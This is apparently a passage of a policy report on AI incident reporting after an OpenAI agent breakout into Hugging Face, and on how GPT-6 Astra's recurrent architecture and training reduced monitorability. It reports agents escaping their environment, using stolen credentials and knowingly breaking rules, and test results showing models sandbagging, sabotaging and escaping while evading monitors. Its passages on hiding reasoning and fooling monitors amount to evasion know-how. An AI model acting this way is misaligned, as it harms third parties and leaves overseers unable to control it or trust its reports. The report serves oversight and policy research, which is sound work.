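The European Union's rules go further. GovAI says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the incident, but that the rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with the industry. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report also has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose.

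### Seven recommendations

In a brief published in September by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, Zaheed Kara observed that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, never through the reporting laws. Each of the brief's seven recommendations corresponds to something that happened in the Hugging Face case.

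| GovAI's recommendation | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff noticed unauthorized internet access in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The main model was never meant for release |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR investigated by invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
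| Specify which data developers must preserve | Transcripts lacked times for individual actions |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI's disclosures brought demands from Congress for more |
| Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, which METR had agreed not to assess |

The rules on preserving data are probably the cheapest of these and the most urgent, because investigators can still interview staff months later but can't recover transcripts that weren't saved.

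How to handle near misses is less obvious. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, even if it didn't, and note that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. They set out design choices that include who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. They also discuss how compulsory reporting above a threshold can work alongside voluntary reporting, and what changes when the agency that collects the reports doesn't regulate the industry.

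American aviation combines compulsory reports to the FAA with confidential reports to NASA, and the same arrangement would suit AI. A law could require developers to report clearly defined events, such as an agent leaving its environment or using stolen credentials. An engineer who is only uneasy about a model's behaviour could report it confidentially to a body with no power to fine the company.

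### An NTSB for AI

Answering Casar's questions would have required an investigation as well as reports. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a Guardian article in which Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The new body could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They wrote that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They added that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

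They would also limit the new body's powers. It could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and could investigate only that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would take priority so that companies didn't face overlapping inquiries.

Investigators at an AI equivalent of the NTSB would need the right to run the model as well as read its transcripts, and secure computers to run it on. They would also need a large budget for analysis. METR's team used $400,000 worth of computing in six days, all of it supplied by the company under investigation. An agency with the same arrangement would also depend on that company's model to read the evidence.

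The agency would also have to investigate quickly. Developers replace models every few months, so aviation's target of a year for a final report would be too slow. METR published six weeks after the attack, faster than almost any air accident inquiry. The agency could first publish findings that other developers can act on immediately, as BEA did with its first recommendations on Air France 447, and publish the full account later.

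*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to make a "national security case" for a model before they deploy it, and then to notify a government agency of incidents. StateScoop reported on an Aspen Policy Academy proposal for a standard way to investigate AI incidents at state level, designed for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A state office could be useful when a system harms local residents, but it would struggle with an incident like this one, where the evidence was on a private company's research servers and the investigators needed people who could analyse an unreleased model.

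### Objections to mandatory reporting

A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the easiest course is to do fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this and argue for minimum requirements. They would also let companies combine and anonymize reports, so that a company isn't singled out for punishment when it finds a fault.

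Developers also worry that a report will be used against them in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The protection would have to be narrow, like the one for pilots who report to NASA. If OpenAI's report had shielded it from any claim by Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses.

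Reporting also takes time, often from the same engineers who have to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice, then a full report once the company has the situation under control. Most of the work in July went into reconstructing events, which OpenAI needed to do anyway. A much broader reporting duty could be a heavy burden, though. Agents often cheat on tests, and a regulator that required a report of every case would receive thousands, too many to read.

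Publishing a full account of how the agents got out would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack, and it could reveal developers' trade secrets. These are reasons to give the complete record to an investigator who will keep it confidential, but they don't justify letting the company decide what the investigator sees.

Klonick (2026) makes a different objection in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The evidence partly supports this. Several of the failures in July were ordinary, including weak isolation, software flaws and an alarm that staff dismissed, and a regulator could address them without settling any question about what AI models want. But the agents knew that they were breaking the rules and carried on. It took 1,300 transcripts to separate the security failures from the model's own conduct,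 and the public has those findings only because OpenAI agreed to let someone examine the transcripts.

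## GPT-6 Astra: when a developer changes the architecture

METR's investigators could explain why agents broke into Hugging Face because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Language models do this partly because an ordinary transformer has no other way to carry out a long chain of reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September, a few days after the technology news site The Information, that OpenAI had changed the architecture in GPT-6 Astra to use recurrent depth. This technique saves computing power but also lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

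### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Suppose a transformer has 60 layers. To produce a token, it runs through the layers once, in order. Attention lets each layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what the model had computed for those tokens before they reached that layer. Information can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but it can't move back down. The model can return a result from layer 60 to layer 1 only by writing it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

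A transformer does a vast number of calculations at once, which helps it find a name in a long document but doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. If every step takes one layer, a chain of 200 steps won't fit into 60 layers, and the model has to write down at least three intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this written reasoning as a rare opportunity to check AI systems for an intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

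### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Researchers also call this a looped transformer. If the 60-layer model runs a block of 20 layers four times and the other 40 layers once, each token passes through

40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layer steps

The model still stores weights for only 60 layers, but it now needs to write down only one intermediate result in the 200-step calculation. If it ran the block 20 times, it would have 440 layer steps and could finish without writing down any intermediate results. The extra runs take computing time but no extra weights. Some designs also vary how many times the block runs for each token, so an inspector would need to know the maximum number of runs as well as the number of layers.

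This count assumes that information never moves from a later stage of the computation back to an earlier one. To save time, transformers store some of each token's activations for later tokens to use, and a layer normally reads only what the same layer stored at the same stage. Suppose the designers of a looped model saved memory by keeping only the activations from the fourth run and letting every run read them. The first run for a new token could then use results that the model reached only in the fourth run for the previous token. Each token could add another 60 steps to a hidden chain of reasoning. After 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 60,000 steps long, although each token would still pass through only 120 steps. An inspector therefore has to ask what a model stores and which layers can read it.

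### Counting operations instead of layers

Layers are a poor unit for comparing architectures, because designers don't agree on what counts as one and some kinds perform more operations in sequence than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, which is the number of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, on the longest path from a model's input to its output. Adding eight numbers takes three operations in a row, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the four totals in pairs, then add the remaining two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n operations in a row, rounded up.

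Suppose a network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two operations (a multiplication and a "max" function), the second takes four (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a "max"), and the output takes three (a multiplication and two rounds of addition). The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Analysts then mark the points that people can read, which in a language model are normally the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest path the computation can take between such points:

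depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit

opaque serial depth = the largest depth(f) over all readable points

Here f is the function that produces one readable point from earlier ones, and a circuit is one way of arranging the simple operations. The definition excludes enormous circuits because a table of every possible input and its answer could have a low depth without helping anyone understand how the model works.

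Finding the best circuit for a large model is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds instead. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. Other architectures behave very differently, as the table shows for a model with L layers, D numbers per token and T tokens of text.

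| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden results from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that feeds its final vector back in, instead of a word, for K steps | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Model that keeps a permanent memory of activations | No fixed limit |

A looped transformer falls between the first and third rows. Redwood Research, which took part in the METR investigation, has its own version of the measure and gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

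depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. For 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the block of 20 layers four times doubles the depth to about 10,320, provided the loops share no stored activations.

Redwood's rules allow more work in each operation than DeepMind's, so Redwood calculates a depth of at most 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of DeepMind's figure. Two companies' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same rules. Redwood suggests that companies apply the same method to their own models and to a public one, and report their models' depth as a multiple of the public model's.

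### What monitors could catch

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in the monitorability of the chain of thought. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and then answer questions about what Astra had done.

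In one group of tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything or told it about a monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap largely, but not always, closed when Astra wrote at length. In one set of health questions, information added by the testers changed Astra's answers, but the justification in its written reasoning looked independent of that information.

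Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this isn't always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures more clumsily. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also tested how Astra behaved when it knew about the monitor. OpenAI told the model to attack a decoy storage system, which it rarely did on its own. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and for some attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack that succeeded. But in a test of deliberate underperformance, mentioning the monitor made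 little difference.

The worst results came when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do secretly | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught less than 11% (nearly 100% for Sol) | Caught almost none (same for Sol) |
| Do badly on programming tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |
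| Sabotage a replica of OpenAI's systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Caught nearly all |
| Escape from a restricted environment | Missed some | Caught all |
| Solve a hard mathematics problem during other work | Detected the working | Caught all |

The figures for monitors that also saw the actions aren't fully comparable. For the first two rows, OpenAI used the first stage of its everyday monitoring system. In the sabotage and mathematics tests, the monitor was told what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which an investigator often wouldn't know.

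The mathematics test fits the argument about depth. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to hide the answers in its code. Astra solved some of them, but the monitor always noticed it working them out. Giving a wrong answer on purpose takes much less reasoning, so it is easier to hide. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably.

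Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, testers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer.

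These tests show Astra's ability to hide something, not how often it would do so unprompted. But some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from reading transcripts, so less informative transcripts weaken that evidence too.

### Forty minutes of working, unwritten

AISI tests what models can do without a chain of thought by giving them competition mathematics problems and allowing no written working. It rates each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it. In September it found that Astra could solve about half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model's training data had included some of the problems.

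AISI published a fuller study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), on 2 December. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the study's figures are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six for the earlier models tested. The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a student, not how many steps the model took. A model that recognizes a useful shortcut may need very few steps.

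The same study found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, but the model still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so only about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

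AISI had predicted much of this in May, when *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts and warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties they tracked were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Outside inspectors may also see less than the developer does. In AISI's September tests, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Astra's raw reasoning was usually understandable but more compressed than Sol's, and it contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

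### Did the new architecture cause the decline?

The first reports alarmed safety researchers, who feared that OpenAI had begun to move its models' reasoning out of sight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says his reply calmed the worst fears, but still describes the design as a move towards more opaque reasoning and discusses how big a step it is.

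Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks the alarm comes from a misunderstanding. Looping adds hidden computation before the next token, but a company could get the same effect from a larger model with more ordinary layers. He also cautions that The Information may have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one.

Redwood Research agrees that a model running 60 layers twice can have about the same depth as a model with 120 layers, but it is concerned about how easily developers could go further. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. From this and the growth in training compute, Redwood estimates that depth in ordinary transformers would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer can double depth in one release by running the whole model twice.

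Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three and a half years earlier, in March 2023. At Redwood's rate, depth would have doubled in that time, so a factor of two would be roughly ordinary growth. But if Sol was still close to GPT-4's depth, most of the increase could have come at once, with Astra. Pachocki gave no separate figure for Sol, so his statement rules out a very deep hidden chain of reasoning but not a sudden doubling.

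OpenAI also says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* presented this as a denial that architecture had reduced monitorability in general. The system card's claim is narrower and leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that this ability and control over the chain of thought tend to rise together, but that doesn't show that one causes the other.

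Training probably accounts for much of the change in control, because OpenAI saw control grow during reinforcement learning, when the architecture stayed the same. The improvement in solving problems without written reasoning is harder to explain. AISI's measure rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra, while Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. The difficulty of the problems a model can solve needn't rise in proportion to its depth, so the extra depth could still have contributed, along with a larger model or better training. Claude Mythos 5.2 also improved at this, but outsiders don't know its architecture either, so its improvement doesn't show whether architecture was a cause.

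Redwood calls the cause unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. It is also consistent with depth having only a small effect. OpenAI could learn more by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and giving both AISI's mathematics test. Outsiders can run this experiment on open models but can't tell whether the result applies to Astra.

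### Reporting depth as a standard

In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish the information that was missing from this dispute. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes they never intend to sell, like the main model in the July incident. They would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would persuade them that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

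Depth suits a common standard because companies can measure it in different designs. The standard for flight recorders sets what a recorder's memory must survive but lets manufacturers choose how to protect it. Similarly, a developer could use any architecture and would have to disclose only how much reasoning could take place between readable points.

An inspector can also check depth before training starts. The architecture is the only part of a model that has something like engineering drawings. DeepMind's public program calculates a bound on depth from the code in a few seconds, while checking one by hand can take several hours. Its results for Gemma 3 were about 28 per cent higher than the hand calculations, which is accurate enough to detect a tenfold change. A company that learned of a problem at this stage could change the design before spending heavily on training.

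Redwood says outsiders could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing staff and giving them a confidential way to report false claims. This would protect trade secrets, but interviews are weak evidence when staff have misunderstood a design or have reasons to play down a change, as Boeing's staff did with MCAS. An outside evaluator could provide a stronger check by running the calculation on the company's computers, confirming that the code matches the model in use, and publishing only the result. DeepMind's program doesn't support every operation, so someone would have to extend it for unfamiliar designs.

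Redwood also wants outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new design or training method greatly increases depth, much as aviation regulators review changes to an approved aircraft. Tying the extra reviews to large increases in depth would avoid a full review of every minor release. But training can make a model harder to monitor without changing its depth, as may have happened with Astra, so the regular reviews would still be needed.

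Depth can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every layer runs two long rescaling routines that each add about 100 operations to Redwood's count. The routines process only 16 numbers at a time and contain no trained weights, so the model can't use them to hide a plan. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests that companies could explain such exceptions. Each exception would need an independent check, because a company could also claim an exception to make a risky design look shallow.

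Some dangers would barely change the measured depth. Redwood's rules count the chain of thought as readable even if training has made it garbled, because nobody can predict that from the design. Agents might also exchange stored activations instead of messages, which would add little depth but could let them coordinate unobserved. METR could read the July agents' message board only because the agents wrote in ordinary language. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose separately whether their agents share activations or keep memories that people can't read.

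A low figure wouldn't make a model safe, and it wouldn't describe the model's training data, tools or tendencies, but regulators could still use the figure to hold companies to their promises. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but its system card doesn't give the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that companies should agree on shared bounds to avoid a race to the bottom. Such an agreement would require a measure that companies could apply before training a model, and depth is easier to calculate at that stage than monitorability.
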